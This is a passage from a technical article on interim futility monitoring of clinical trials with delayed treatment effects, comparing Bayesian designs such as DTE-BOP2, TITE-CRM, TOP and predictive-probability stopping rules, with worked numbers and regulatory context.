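|---|---|---|
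| Events at the control hazard | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Months at the control hazard | 60 + 19 = 79 | 60 + 49 = 109 |
| Events after the delay | 4 | 1 |
| Months after the delay | 51 | 21 |
| Distribution of K, with the prior added | Beta(8, 5) | Beta(11, 2) |
| Share of time at the control hazard, with the prior added | 89/150 = 0.593 | 119/150 = 0.793 |
| Probability that the treatment is worse | 42% | 26% |

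Both columns use the same patients. With a two-month delay, the events at months 3, 4 and 5 count against the treatment, but if the delay is six months, they happened before the treatment could have worked, so they raise the estimate of the control hazard instead.

The difference can determine whether a trial stops. In Cai and Pan's main example, the interim look comes after 28 of 40 patients per group, and the trial stops if the probability that the treatment is worse exceeds 33.5%. At that threshold, the invented trial would stop if T is two months and continue if T is six.

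An analyst who starts by giving the two delays equal probability can use the data to update those probabilities. The invented data are about 1.5 times as probable under the six-month delay, because the treated patients had most of their events early, so the probability of that delay rises from 50% to about 60%. Weighting the two answers by the updated probabilities gives a 32% probability that the treatment is worse, and the trial narrowly continues. Salsbury and colleagues' model does the same over a continuous range of delays. Cai and Pan instead apply their formula at a given delay and use the prior on T to set thresholds that give acceptable error rates on average and at both ends of the range.

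The prior on the hazards matters too. By default, Cai and Pan expect the average time to an event after the delay to be twice that in the control group, and give each prior the weight of about four events. Before the first patient enters, this implies only a 17% probability that the treatment is worse. In the invented trial, with the default adjusted to a control average of ten months, the answers would be 23% for a two-month delay and 15% for a six-month one, so the trial would continue in both cases. Cai and Pan describe these priors as weakly informative, which is fair for a trial with a hundred events but not for an interim analysis when only two or three patients have had an event after the delay.

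Cai and Pan compared their design, DTE-BOP2, with the earlier design it is based on, BOP2, which assumes a constant hazard ratio. They simulated trials of 80 patients in which an effective treatment started to work after 2.25 months. BOP2 found the treatment effective in 42% of trials and DTE-BOP2 in 82.5%. Most of this difference arose at the interim look, where BOP2 wrongly stopped 48% of the trials and DTE-BOP2 only 8%. However, DTE-BOP2 also stopped fewer trials of ineffective treatments at that look, 47% compared with 70% for BOP2. Both designs kept false positives below 10%.

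The size of a trial planned this way depends heavily on the guessed delay. In their main example, Cai and Pan redesign CheckMate 017, a trial of the immunotherapy nivolumab in lung cancer, and assume that the drug lengthens the median time to progression or death from 2.8 to 3.5 months. If the delay is two months, HR* has to be 0.53 to produce that improvement. If it is two and a half months, so little time remains before the median that HR* has to be 0.30. The design needs 40 patients per group if the best guess for the delay is 2.28 months, and 63 if it is 2 months. Nobody can read a delay off a survival curve to within a week or two, so the larger figure is safer.

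### Giving partial credit to pending patients

Many early trials record a yes-or-no outcome within a fixed window, such as whether a tumour shrinks within four months or a serious side effect occurs within three. At an interim look, some patients are still pending. Liu, Yin and Yuan (2013), in *Bayesian data augmentation dose finding with continual reassessment method and delayed toxicity*, explain why an analyst cannot leave them out. A side effect is recorded as soon as it happens, but a patient without one stays pending until the window closes. Suppose ten patients start on the same day and two have a side effect in the first month. After that month, only those two have a final outcome, so the rate among complete cases is 100%. Counting the other eight as free of side effects gives 20%, which is probably too low.

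The time-to-event continual reassessment method, or TITE-CRM, lies between these extremes. Cheung and Chappell introduced it in *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities* (2000) for finding the highest tolerable dose. After each group of patients, the method updates an estimated curve of toxicity against dose, and the next group receives the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target, often 20% to 30%.

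A pending patient gets a weight w equal to the fraction of the window completed. If the estimated risk at a dose is p, the patient contributes 1 − w × p to the likelihood. With a risk of 30%, someone who is a third of the way through contributes 0.9, and someone who has finished without a side effect contributes 0.7. A patient who has had a side effect gets full weight. This method treats pending patients like the censored rows in the delay model, but also assumes that side effects occur evenly across the window.

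Late side effects are common enough that trials need such a method. Barnett, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Dose finding studies for therapies with late-onset toxicities*, cite a review of 445 patients in 36 trials in which 57% of severe side effects came after the first cycle of treatment. In their simulations comparing eight methods, a modified TITE-CRM was one of the two that performed best overall.

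The weights need not rise in a straight line. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a head and neck cancer trial that combined radiotherapy with the drug AZD6738. A patient's weight was 60% after 8 weeks, 80% after 12 weeks and 100% after a year. Straight-line weights would have given 15% after 8 weeks. The investigators in effect assumed that 60% of the side effects seen within a year would appear in the first 8 weeks.

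If side effects come later than the weights imply, the method underestimates the risk. Suppose twelve patients are two thirds of the way through a three-month window and none has had a side effect. Straight-line weights count them as eight fully observed patients without side effects, which gives an estimated risk of 10% under a flat prior. But if the drug causes side effects only in the third month, these patients provide no evidence of safety. *Practical modifications to the time-to-event continual reassessment method* reports that TITE-CRM raises doses too aggressively when patients enrol quickly and toxicity comes late. To address this, *Monitoring late-onset toxicities in phase I trials* proposes pausing enrolment when the predicted risk to the next patients is too high.

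Liu and colleagues estimate the timing of side effects instead of fixing it in advance. Their program repeatedly fills in each pending patient's outcome at random, using the current estimates, then re-estimates both the risk and the timing from the completed data. At a dose with a 30% risk, a patient who is halfway through the window with no side effect would have about an 18% chance of one in the second half if side effects were evenly spread. If the side effects seen so far have mostly come late, the program raises that figure.

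*TOP* (Lin, Coleman and Yuan, 2018) describes a trial design that applies partial credit to benefits. In its example, 20 patients have entered a trial in which a tumour response can take up to 120 days. Eleven have a final result, and three of those responded. The other nine have 360 days of follow-up between them, so they count as three patients at 120 days each. The trial has three responses in 14 effective patients, a response rate of 21%. The rate would be 27% if the analyst dropped the pending patients and 15% if the analyst counted them all as failures.

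Lin and colleagues calculate the decision table before the trial begins. With 20 patients enrolled and three responses, a trial continues if the effective number is below 15.4, so the example trial continues. If all 20 had finished and only three had responded, it would stop. Enrolment pauses when too many patients are pending and there are not yet enough responses to continue safely. In simulations with a single yes-or-no outcome, TOP had about the same power as a design that waits for every result, and its trials were 4 to 10 months shorter on average.

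Lin and colleagues report that TOP also performs well with other patterns of response. But if a treatment cannot produce any response in the first 60 days, the straight-line credit is too high. Six of the nine pending patients have been in the trial for less than 60 days and should count as zero. If responses then come evenly over the remaining 60 days, the other three together count as only 0.8 of a patient, not the 1.9 that TOP assigns. The response rate would be three in 11.8, or 25%. For a delayed effect, the weight should therefore stay at zero until T, which again requires a prior on T.

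### Predicting the late outcome from an early marker

Another way to use patients with short follow-up is to measure a surrogate endpoint, which changes sooner and stands in for the outcome that matters. In cancer trials, the outcome that matters is usually overall survival, and the surrogate is often progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies.

Fougeray, Vidot and colleagues (2024), in *Futility Interim Analysis Based on Probability of Success Using a Surrogate Endpoint*, build a futility rule on this idea for a colorectal cancer trial. They use earlier trials to estimate how the effect on progression-free survival relates to the effect on overall survival. At an early look, they convert the observed effect on progression-free survival into a prior for the effect on overall survival, then predict whether the trial will succeed. The rule works considerably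 better than one that doesn't use progression-free survival when the new trial follows the historical pattern.

A marker can replace the outcome only if treatments' effects on the marker predict their effects on the outcome. A correlation between patients is not enough. People whose tumours shrink tend to live longer, whichever drug they take, but a drug that shrinks more tumours may not lengthen life, because it may also be toxic or the tumours may soon return. Learning whether the marker can replace the outcome requires many trials that measured both.

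*An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* describes how bevacizumab won approval for breast cancer after one trial found that it delayed progression. Later trials found a smaller delay, no gain in survival and more toxicity, and the regulator revoked the approval. The article also cites an analysis in which studying progression instead of survival saved a median of only about 11 months.

A marker can also miss a real benefit, which is a likely problem in immunotherapy. In the tremelimumab trial, response rates were similar in the two groups, even though responses to the antibody lasted much longer. *Evaluation of classical clinical endpoints as surrogates for overall survival*, a meta-analysis of drugs that release the immune system's brakes, found no standard marker good enough to replace survival. The hazard ratio for progression at six months came closest, predicting survival moderately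 well for drugs given alone. In lung cancer, *Validating ORR and PFS as surrogate endpoints* found that the strength of the relationship between marker and survival differs between types of trial, so a pattern learned from chemotherapy may not apply to a drug that works differently.

The effect on the marker may also appear late. In CheckMate 017, the progression-free survival curves overlapped for about two and a half months and the overall survival curves for about three, so a look at month 2 would have been uninformative with either measure.

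Fougeray and colleagues protect their rule by mixing the marker-based prior with a vague one, which gains weight if the survival data contradict the prediction. In their tests, the rule performed acceptably even when the new trial departed sharply from the historical pattern. But this protection requires enough deaths to reveal the contradiction, and early analyses rely on a marker because few patients have died.

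## Turning the model into a stopping rule

To turn a posterior for the delay and the later effect into a stopping rule, the designer has to choose a quantity to monitor and a threshold for it. Cai and Pan's design monitors the posterior probability that the treatment is worse than the control and stops if that probability is too high. Salsbury and colleagues monitor the predictive probability that the final analysis will succeed and stop if it is too low. The two kinds of rule can lead to different decisions from the same data.

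### Does it work, or will the trial show it?

Suppose a trial will end after 840 events and succeed if the final z-score is above 1.96. The prior is flat and the effect, if any, is constant. At an interim look the z-score is 1.0 in the treatment's favour. The posterior probability that the treatment works is then 84%, however many events the trial has recorded. The predictive probability also depends on the information fraction *f*:

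predictive probability = Φ((z − 1.96√f) / √(1 − f))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Events so far | Observed HR | Probability that the treatment works | Predictive probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 0.87 | 84% | 51% |
| 420 | 0.91 | 84% | 29% |
| 630 | 0.92 | 84% | 8% |
| 756 | 0.93 | 84% | 0.3% |

The posterior is the same at 210 events and at 756, but the trial has an even chance of success at the first look and almost none at the second, because the last 84 events cannot raise the z-score far enough. A posterior rule that made sense at both looks would need a different threshold for each.

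A futility decision is about the future of the trial. *The utility of Bayesian predictive probabilities for interim monitoring of clinical trials* (Saville, Connor and colleagues, 2014) argues that, of the usual measures, only the predictive probability properly accounts for the data still to come. A designer can therefore use one threshold throughout the trial, as *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* also points out.

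Saville and colleagues saw a similar advantage when outcomes arrive late. A trial may have enrolled enough patients to succeed before many of their outcomes are known, and the committee then needs to know whether it can stop enrolling and wait. *Simulation‐Based Bayesian Predictive Probability of Success for Interim Monitoring of Clinical Trials* describes stopping enrolment if the trial is likely enough to succeed with its current patients, then running the analysis once their follow-up is complete.

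The posterior is the better quantity when the committee would act on the answer immediately. If a drug is probably killing people, it hardly matters whether a final test would reach significance. A committee that stops a trial for a low predictive probability should not announce that the treatment failed, because it may still work.

### Simulating the rest of the trial

With a delayed effect there is no simple formula for the predictive probability, so Salsbury and colleagues estimate it by simulation:

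1. Draw one set of values for the control hazard, T and HR* from the posterior.
2. Simulate what happens to every patient who has not yet had an event, including those who have not yet enrolled.
3. Add the simulated follow-up to the real interim data and run the planned final test, here the log-rank test.
4. Record whether the test succeeds.
5. Repeat with new draws. The predictive probability is the share of successes.

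The delay complicates step 2 because patients in the same group now face different risks. For a constant control hazard of 0.1 per month, the table gives the chance of an event in the next six months (or the first six months, for a patient yet to enrol) under three possible draws.

| Patient at the look | T = 3 months, HR* = 0.5 | T = 6 months, HR* = 0.5 | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45% | 45% | 45% |
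| Treated, yet to enrol | 36% | 45% | 45% |
| Treated, event-free at month 2 | 30% | 39% | 45% |
| Treated, event-free at month 8 | 26% | 26% | 45% |

A treated patient at month 2 stays at the control hazard for one more month if T is three months, and for four more if T is six. If the interim data are compatible with both values, some simulated trials use one and some use the other, so the prediction reflects the uncertainty about the delay.

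Salsbury and colleagues recommend between 1,000 and 10,000 repetitions. When the true predictive probability is 10%, 1,000 independent repetitions estimate it with a standard error of about one percentage point, and 10,000 reduce that error to 0.3 points. A committee whose estimate falls close to the threshold should use the larger number.

The simulated final test is the ordinary log-rank test, so the method doesn't compensate for a trial that is too small to detect a delayed effect. If most draws have a long delay, the predictive probability will be low even when HR* is favourable.

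### Calibrating the threshold

Salsbury and colleagues illustrate the rule with their planned lung cancer trial, which compares an imaginary immunotherapy with docetaxel. The trial enrols 1,200 patients over 24 months and ends after 840 events. Its single futility look comes after 420 events, at about 19.5 months, when about 975 patients have enrolled.

To choose a threshold, they simulated 2,000 interim datasets in each of three scenarios and calculated the predictive probability for each dataset. The table shows how often the probability fell below various thresholds.

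| Stop if the predictive probability is below | Useless treatment | HR 0.8 after a 3-month delay | HR 0.8 from the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 58% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.10 | 69% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.20 | 81% | 11.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.50 | 94% | 30.3% | 12.8% |

They chose a threshold of 0.10. If useless and delayed-effect treatments are equally common, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 stops nearly five additional trials of useless treatments for each additional trial of a delayed-effect treatment. The ratio falls to two to one when the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.20. From 0.20 to 0.50, the rule stops more additional trials of delayed-effect treatments than of useless ones.

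The choice of 0.10 was a judgement, but Salsbury and colleagues also give a formal procedure for choosing the threshold. The designer sets a minimum acceptable power, simulates the trial under each chosen scenario, discards any threshold that lowers power below the minimum in any scenario, and picks the highest one left. When the treatment does nothing, a higher threshold stops more trials early, so the highest remaining threshold leads to the fewest patients being enrolled.

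The 0.10 threshold is specific to this example, and the designer has to repeat the calibration whenever the prior, the recruitment rate or the date of the look changes. The expert here gives the treatment a 90% chance of having some effect, which raises the predictive probability after any given set of data. With a more sceptical prior, the same threshold would stop more trials of both kinds.

### Comparison with a log-rank rule

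To see whether the extra modelling helps, Salsbury and colleagues compared their rule with one based on the log-rank z-score at the same look. The z-score rule stops the trial if the score is below 0.517, which corresponds to an observed hazard ratio above about 0.95. They chose this cut-off so that both rules would stop about 69% of trials of a useless treatment. All the designs in the table can also stop early for benefit at three quarters of the events, using conventional boundaries. Each figure comes from 100,000 simulated trials.

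| | No futility rule | Predictive rule | Log-rank rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Useless treatment** | | | |
| Stopped for futility | – | 68.7% | 69.6% |
| False positives | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Average length, months | 29.4 | 22.1 | 22.0 |
| **HR 0.8 after a 3-month delay** | | | |
| Stopped for futility | – | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Power | 69.5% | 68.8% | 66.2% |
| **HR 0.8 from the first day** | | | |
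| Stopped for futility | – | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Power | 88.7% | 88.3% | 87.5% |

With a three-month delay, the predictive rule makes about a third as many wrongful stops as the log-rank rule. Its power is only 2.6 percentage points higher, because most of the trials that either rule stops would have failed anyway. About one in eight trials that the predictive rule stops would have succeeded, compared with about one in five for the log-rank rule.

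Both rules look worse when compared with a trial that has no interim looks, which has 71.7% power. The predictive design loses 2.9 percentage points of power and the log-rank design loses 5.5, although the paper's text gives the log-rank loss as 0.9. Most of the predictive design's loss comes from the early look for benefit, not from the futility rule.

The predictive rule does better because it accounts for when the events happened. For example, two invented trials might each have 200 events in the treated group and 220 in the control group at the interim look.

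| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the first 3 months, treated and control | 67 and 67 | 54 and 80 |
| Later events, treated and control | 133 and 153 | 146 and 140 |
| Approximate later HR | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Chance of final success, if the later HR continues | 26% | 1% |

The overall HR is about 0.91 in both trials, so both continue under the log-rank rule. But if the treatment cannot act for the first three months, the early difference in trial B must be luck, and its later events show no benefit. Most of the remaining events will also be late, so trial B has almost no chance of succeeding, while trial A has a reasonable one. The full predictive calculation would separate the trials less sharply, because it allows for delays other than three months and for chance in the later events.

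Salsbury and colleagues also simulated treatments drawn at random from the expert's prior. The chance of success averaged over this prior, which statisticians call assurance, is 60.1% without a futility rule, 59.7% with the predictive rule and 58.6% with the log-rank rule. The predictive rule stops 19.6% of these trials but lowers assurance by only 0.4 points, so about one in 50 of the stopped trials would have succeeded.

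Only 10% of the treatments in that simulation are useless, and they account for about 7 of the 19.6 percentage points. Roughly two thirds of the stops therefore involve treatments that work, though probably most of these have an effect too weak or too late for this trial to have detected. Stopping is a sensible way for the company to save money, but a patient might want someone to run a larger trial.

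### How much the prior contributes

The simulated treatment has a delay of three months and a later HR of 0.8, exactly the medians the expert gave. A rough calculation suggests how much this match helps the predictive rule. At the look, about 134 of the 420 events would come from patients' first three months. A log-rank rule that ignored those events and still stopped 69% of trials of a useless treatment would wrongly stop about 8.5% of trials of the delayed treatment, compared with 15.3% for the standard log-rank rule and 5.5% for the predictive rule. So ignoring the early events would give about two thirds of the improvement without a Bayesian model, though this depends on being right about the delay.

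The rest of the improvement probably comes from the control group. Even when the effect is immediate and constant, the predictive rule makes fewer wrongful stops, 1.4% against 3.9%. Modelling the delay cannot explain this, because there is no delay and the log-rank test already makes close to the best possible use of the trial's own data. But the analysis also starts from a control curve fitted to three earlier docetaxel trials, and Salsbury and colleagues simulated their control patients from the average of that same fit. In effect, this gives the predictive rule a large additional control group that matches the new one perfectly.

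Real control groups often differ from earlier ones. If patients in the new trial are healthier than those in the old ones, the historical data make the expected control hazard too high. The treated patients then look better than they should, and trials of useless treatments continue. If the new patients are sicker, the treated patients look worse than they should, which can stop a trial of an effective drug. The randomised comparison would protect the final test from either mistake, but it only partly protects the prediction. Salsbury and colleagues don't test the effect of this kind of mismatch, but designers who use historical controls at the interim look should test it.

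### When the delay is longer than expected

Salsbury and colleagues update their estimate of the delay as data arrive, which should make their rule less fragile than one that assumes a three-month delay. But none of their fixed scenarios has a delay longer than three months. Their closest test of a wrong guess is the scenario with an immediate effect, which is easier to handle than a longer delay because more of the benefit is visible at the interim analysis.

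Suppose the true delay is six months. The expert's prior gives this length or longer a chance of only about 6%, if there is a delay at all. The approximation used above gives these results for the same trial, with a later HR of 0.8:

| | True delay 3 months | True delay 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Events at the look that come after the delay | 68% | 39% |
| Wrongly stopped by the log-rank rule | 15% | 35% |
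| Wrongly stopped by a log-rank rule that ignores the first 3 months | 8.5% | 28% |
| Power with no interim looks | 72% | 43% |

The predictive rule, which these results do not cover, should do somewhat better because it gives some weight to longer delays and uses the historical controls. But its rate of wrongful stops would probably still be several times the reported 5.5%. Many of the wrongly stopped trials would have failed anyway, because the longer delay has already reduced the power to 43%. The committee would be right that such a trial was unlikely to succeed, even though the drug worked.

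If the prior makes the delay somewhat too long, trials of useless treatments tend to continue, because the model attributes the lack of early benefit to the delay. The designer can discover this before the trial starts by simulating a useless treatment, which has no delay to guess. But the rate of wrongly stopping trials of effective treatments depends on the true delay, so the designer will see that danger only by simulating delays that the experts consider unlikely.

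The formal procedure for choosing a threshold can include such a scenario by limiting how much the futility rule itself reduces power, for example to two percentage points at any delay up to six months. A fixed minimum for power would not work. If the minimum were 65%, a six-month delay would rule out every threshold, because the trial would fall short even without a futility rule.

Salsbury and colleagues suggest getting much of this information from simulations the designer has already run. Each simulated trial has a delay drawn from the prior, so the designer can sort the trials by delay into four equal groups and report the results for each. In the lung cancer example, the group with the longest delays would contain those over about four months. An average over the whole prior can hide poor performance in that group. If the experts seem overconfident, the designer can give the shortest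 and longest groups more weight and recalculate the average.

The sensitivity analysis they report varies only the expert's two probabilities. If 80% of treatments have some effect instead of 90%, assurance under the predictive rule falls from 59.7% to 53.2%, and the share of trials stopped rises from 19.6% to 25.0%. If 80% of the effects are delayed instead of 70%, assurance falls by only about one point. Assurance therefore depends more on whether the drug works than on whether its effect is delayed. Both changes alter the mix of simulated treatments but keep the interim prior and the threshold fixed, so the analysis doesn't show what happens when the committee's own prior is wrong about the length of the delay.

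### Repeated looks

Some Bayesians argue that taking several interim looks at a trial carries no penalty. The posterior depends on the prior and the data, not on how often it is calculated or why the trial stopped. An analyst who sees the same 200 events should therefore reach the same posterior whether this is the first look or the tenth, but each look is another chance to cross the stopping threshold.

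Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, simulated both sides of this disagreement. Their trials take up to 500 measurements and stop for success as soon as the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 95%. The second column below shows how often trials with an almost flat prior end in a success claim when the true effect is exactly zero. The other two columns show the share of success claims that are false when the true effects vary and half of the treatments are beneficial.

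| Looks | Success claims when the effect is zero, almost flat prior | False share of claims, analyst's prior correct | False share of claims, almost flat prior but small true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 5 | 13% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 100 | 31% | 3.6% | 26% |
| 500 | 40% | 4.3% | 31% |

If the analyst's prior is correct, stopping at a 95% posterior keeps the false share below 5%. The share still rises with more looks, because a trial with one look often ends with a posterior well above 95%, whereas a trial with constant looks stops as soon as the posterior reaches 95%. If the true effects are much smaller than the prior implies, the 5% limit no longer holds, and each further look increases the false share.

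The defenders of unlimited looks are therefore right about the posterior, but the number of looks still matters to anyone who isn't certain of the prior. A regulator usually isn't, and companies and regulators can reasonably hold different priors about the same drug. In these simulations, a strongly sceptical prior keeps the type I error rate at 4% even with 500 looks, but with only one look it cuts power from 80% to 61%.

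Extra futility looks cannot increase false positives, since they only remove chances to claim success, but they can stop trials of treatments that work. If the prior is correct and a trial stops whenever the predictive probability of success is below 10%, then on average fewer than one in ten of the stopped trials would have succeeded, however often the committee looks.

But that average covers all the treatments possible under the prior. If a treatment's benefit is long delayed, each early look adds a chance of stopping before the benefit appears. The designer therefore has to simulate the complete schedule instead of calibrating one look and repeating it. Salsbury and colleagues allow only one futility look, partly because each look within a simulated trial requires a new posterior and thousands of further simulated trials.

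### What regulators expect

*On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) describes two ways to keep the type I error rate at a chosen level when stopping for success based on a Bayesian posterior. The designer can use a more conservative prior or raise the thresholds to account for the planned looks. Some tests control the error rate for any number of looks, but they have less power.

Salsbury and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using the Bayesian model only for futility. The trial succeeds only if its z-score exceeds a conventional boundary, which is 2.241 at three quarters of the events and 2.047 at the end. The prior can cause the trial to stop too soon or too late, but it cannot turn a failed trial into a success. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* describes futility stopping as one of the most standard uses of predictive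 probability in submissions to regulators.

FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods, issued in January 2026, mainly covers the more difficult case in which the Bayesian analysis itself provides the evidence that a drug works. In its *Guidance Recap Podcast*, FDA explains that the usual criterion, based on the type I error rate, may not suit some Bayesian designs, such as those that borrow information from earlier studies. A sponsor would more often define success as a high enough posterior probability that the effect exceeds a stated size.

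Sponsors still have to study error rates. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the draft as asking them to state their success criteria explicitly, justify the prior, evaluate the design's operating characteristics in advance and make the computations transparent enough for reviewers to check. For a delayed effect, a sponsor could meet the request for operating characteristics with a table showing how often the trial would stop wrongly at several delays, including some that the experts thought unlikely.

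The two main documents, FDA's Bayesian guidance and ICH's E20 guideline on adaptive designs, are not binding. FDA labels its guidance a draft that is not for implementation, and the Federal Register (2026) invited comments until 13 March. E20 became a consensus draft in June 2025, and FDA published it for comment that September. In June 2026 the ICH assembly adopted an annex on good clinical practice as a final guideline, but not E20, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. The assembly scheduled its next meeting for 17 and 18 November 2026, so anyone planning a trial should check whether ICH has since finalised E20.

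## Choosing when to look

Salsbury and colleagues schedule the futility look in their lung cancer trial once half of the planned events have occurred. A designer can also schedule a look once a set number of patients have enrolled, or once patients have spent a set time in the trial. The choice matters when a treatment takes effect late, because a count of events or patients doesn't show how many patients have passed the delay (T).

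### Events, enrolment or follow-up

Scheduling a look at a set number of events largely fixes how precise the estimated hazard ratio will be, but not when the look will happen. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials* (2026) points out that when events come more slowly than planned, the look either happens late or goes ahead with less information. It develops an alternative that fixes the dates and predicts how many more events will have occurred by each one. An event count also doesn't distinguish early events from late ones, so Korn and Freidlin added a condition on the share of late events.

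Scheduling a look by enrolment count, as Cai and Pan do in their randomised design, makes its date easier to forecast, but the amount of follow-up then depends on how quickly the patients arrived. Suppose a look is scheduled for when the 24th patient enrols, and the treatment takes four months to work. The table compares two speeds of enrolment, assuming that nobody has an event or leaves the trial.

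| | One patient a month | Four patients a month |
|---|---|---|
| **Look at the 24th enrolment** | | |
| Month of the look | 23 | 5 |
| Total follow-up, patient-months | 276 | 60 |
| Follow-up past the delay, patient-months | 190 | 4 |
| **Look six months later, same 24 patients** | | |
| Month of the look | 29 | 11 |
| Total follow-up, patient-months | 420 | 204 |
| Follow-up past the delay, patient-months | 324 | 108 |

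When each trial enrols its 24th patient, the slow trial has nearly 50 times as much follow-up past the delay as the fast one. Waiting another six months helps the fast trial most. It also guarantees that each patient has had at least two months in which the treatment could work, or at least 48 patient-months in total, however fast they enrolled.

A follow-up requirement can be looser than this. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues scheduled looks for when 30%, 40% or 50% of patients had completed 24 weeks, so the remaining patients could have any amount of follow-up.

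### Fixing the group, then waiting

Pan and Cai (2026), in *Interim Monitoring as an Information—Time Alignment Problem*, build a design around a minimum follow-up. They call it WCR, for "window-cohort with calibrated follow-up requirement". The first N patients form a fixed group, and the look takes place once the last of them has been in the trial for a time X:

time of look = enrolment date of the Nth patient + X

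Enrolment continues during the wait, but the newer patients count only in the final analysis.

Their example is a trial that enrols about five children a year with rhabdomyosarcoma, a rare cancer of muscle-like tissue. It is a single-arm trial, so every patient receives the new treatment and the investigators compare the results with those of earlier patients. Of the earlier patients, 62% were free of events after two years, and the investigators hope for 80% with the new treatment.

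Pan and Cai found 147 combinations of N and X that would stop at least 40% of trials of a useless treatment and at most 10% of trials of an effective one. Smaller groups need longer waits. For example, nine patients with a 12-month wait meet both limits, as do eleven with a six-month wait. The combination that enrols the fewest patients on average when the treatment is useless has 15 patients in the fixed group, an 18-month wait and 41 patients in total. The trial stops if the posterior tail, here the probability that the true two-year figure is below 62%, is 0.34 or more.

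In a simulated trial of an effective treatment, the 15th patient enrolled at 20.9 months, so the look came at 38.9 months. By then, two of the 15 had had an event, compared with about six expected from the historical curve over the same follow-up. The posterior tail was 0.017, far below the cutoff of 0.34, so the trial continued. It ended with eight events among 41 patients and a tail of 0.005, low enough to declare success. Over 10,000 simulations, the rule stopped 60% of trials of a useless treatment and 10% of trials of an effective one.

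Pan and Cai also compared WCR with established single-arm designs. For this comparison they assumed a constant hazard, which led to a fixed group of 19, a wait of only three months and a maximum of 45 patients. The table shows averages for a useless treatment, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | WCR | Event count | Enrolment count, then a two-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients enrolled | 29.6 | 25.4 | 31.4 |
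| Month of the look | 46.1 (10.2) | 46.8 (15.3) | 57.5 (8.9) |
| Month of the final analysis | 128.8 (15.8) | 98.7 (21.0) | 133.8 (16.5) |

The event-count design enrols the fewest patients and finishes first, but its dates are the hardest to predict. Its weakness is that events become rare when the treatment works. The final analysis needs 12 events, so if only 20% of patients have one within two years, the trial must enrol about 60 patients instead of the planned 42. The average trial then lasts 13.2 years, and one in 20 lasts more than 19 years. Pan and Cai acknowledge that a real sponsor would step in long before that, but the trial would then end with less information than planned.

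The third column shows Simon's two-stage design, a standard method for small cancer trials. Pan and Cai class it as enrolment-driven, but it also fixes a group of 14 patients and requires a two-year result from each before the analysis. This makes it close to a WCR design with the longest possible wait. WCR allows an earlier look because it uses partial follow-up.

Two other designs in the study look as soon as a set number of patients have enrolled. Pan and Cai compared them with a version of WCR that estimates a hazard ratio, with a fixed group of 13 and a three-month wait. One was a two-stage log-rank design that looks at the 16th enrolment. When the treatment was useless, it enrolled 22.2 patients on average and its look came at month 38.4, compared with 19.5 patients and month 31.8 for WCR. The other, a single-arm version of BOP2, produced 17% false positives against a target of 5%,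 but Pan and Cai had held it to the same total of 25 patients as WCR, so the comparison isn't fair. Their own search sometimes produced a wait of zero, which is the same as looking once a set number of patients have enrolled. In the version of WCR that estimates two-year survival, the design with the fewest expected patients had a wait of three months if the hazard was constant, and 18 months if the hazard rose over time so that events came later.

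The bigger limitation is that, without a control group, the result depends on the historical curve. Pan and Cai took designs calibrated for a constant hazard and tested them on patients whose hazard followed the pattern in an earlier rhabdomyosarcoma trial. The false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 7.4% in the version that estimates two-year survival, and from 5% to 59% in the version that estimates a hazard ratio. It stayed at about 5% in the event-count design.

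Pan and Cai mention delayed effects as a reason for the design, but none of the simulated treatments had one. The timing formula needs only enrolment dates, so a randomised trial could use it after recalibrating N, X and the thresholds. For a slow treatment, X should exceed the longest plausible delay, because each patient is guaranteed only X − T of follow-up in which the treatment could work.

### Enrolment during the wait

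Patients who enrol during the wait may receive a useless treatment without contributing to the decision to stop it. Pan and Cai measure the expected number of these patients, which is roughly the enrolment rate multiplied by X. At five patients a year and an 18-month wait, the number is about 7.6, with about eight months of follow-up each by the look. A designer can limit this number when choosing N and X.

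A large trial can enrol many patients during a wait. The lung cancer trial enrols 50 patients a month, so a six-month wait would add 300, half of them on the new drug.

Pausing enrolment avoids this. In *Two-stage futility analysis in phase III adaptive trials with time-to-event endpoint* (2012), Li and Chen propose a first look at 20% of the planned events. If the trial then has at least a 70% chance of passing a second look at 30%, enrolment continues and the committee skips the second look. Otherwise, enrolment pauses until the second look, when the committee either resumes enrolment or ends the trial.

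Li and Chen, statisticians at the drug company Merck, simulated trials of 660 patients in which the treatment had no effect for the first four months. The table shows power for three values of the hazard ratio after those four months.

| Hazard ratio after month 4 | No futility look | One look at 20% of events | One look at 30% of events | Two looks with a possible pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 83% | 63% | 65% | 70% |
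| 0.7 | 56% | 40% | 43% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The pause recovers some of the lost power, but in the first row the trial still has 13 percentage points less power than it would with no futility look. Li and Chen also report lower costs with the pause than with a single look at 30%, but those figures are less reliable. A delay makes no difference for a treatment that never works, so the expected cost of the same single-look design should match across tables, but it is 43% of the full budget in one and 50% in another.

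*Properties of the weighted log-rank test in the design of confirmatory studies* (2018) advises against any futility look when the effect is delayed, because the risk of stopping a trial of an effective treatment is too high. Li and Chen's results support that advice for looks at 20% or 30% of events. It may not apply to later looks, since Korn and Freidlin found that a cautious rule starting at half of the events lost almost no power.

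Pausing enrollment also has practical drawbacks. Li and Chen note that trials more often keep enrolling, because this is easier to run and helps keep the trial on schedule.

### Patients treated but not yet measured

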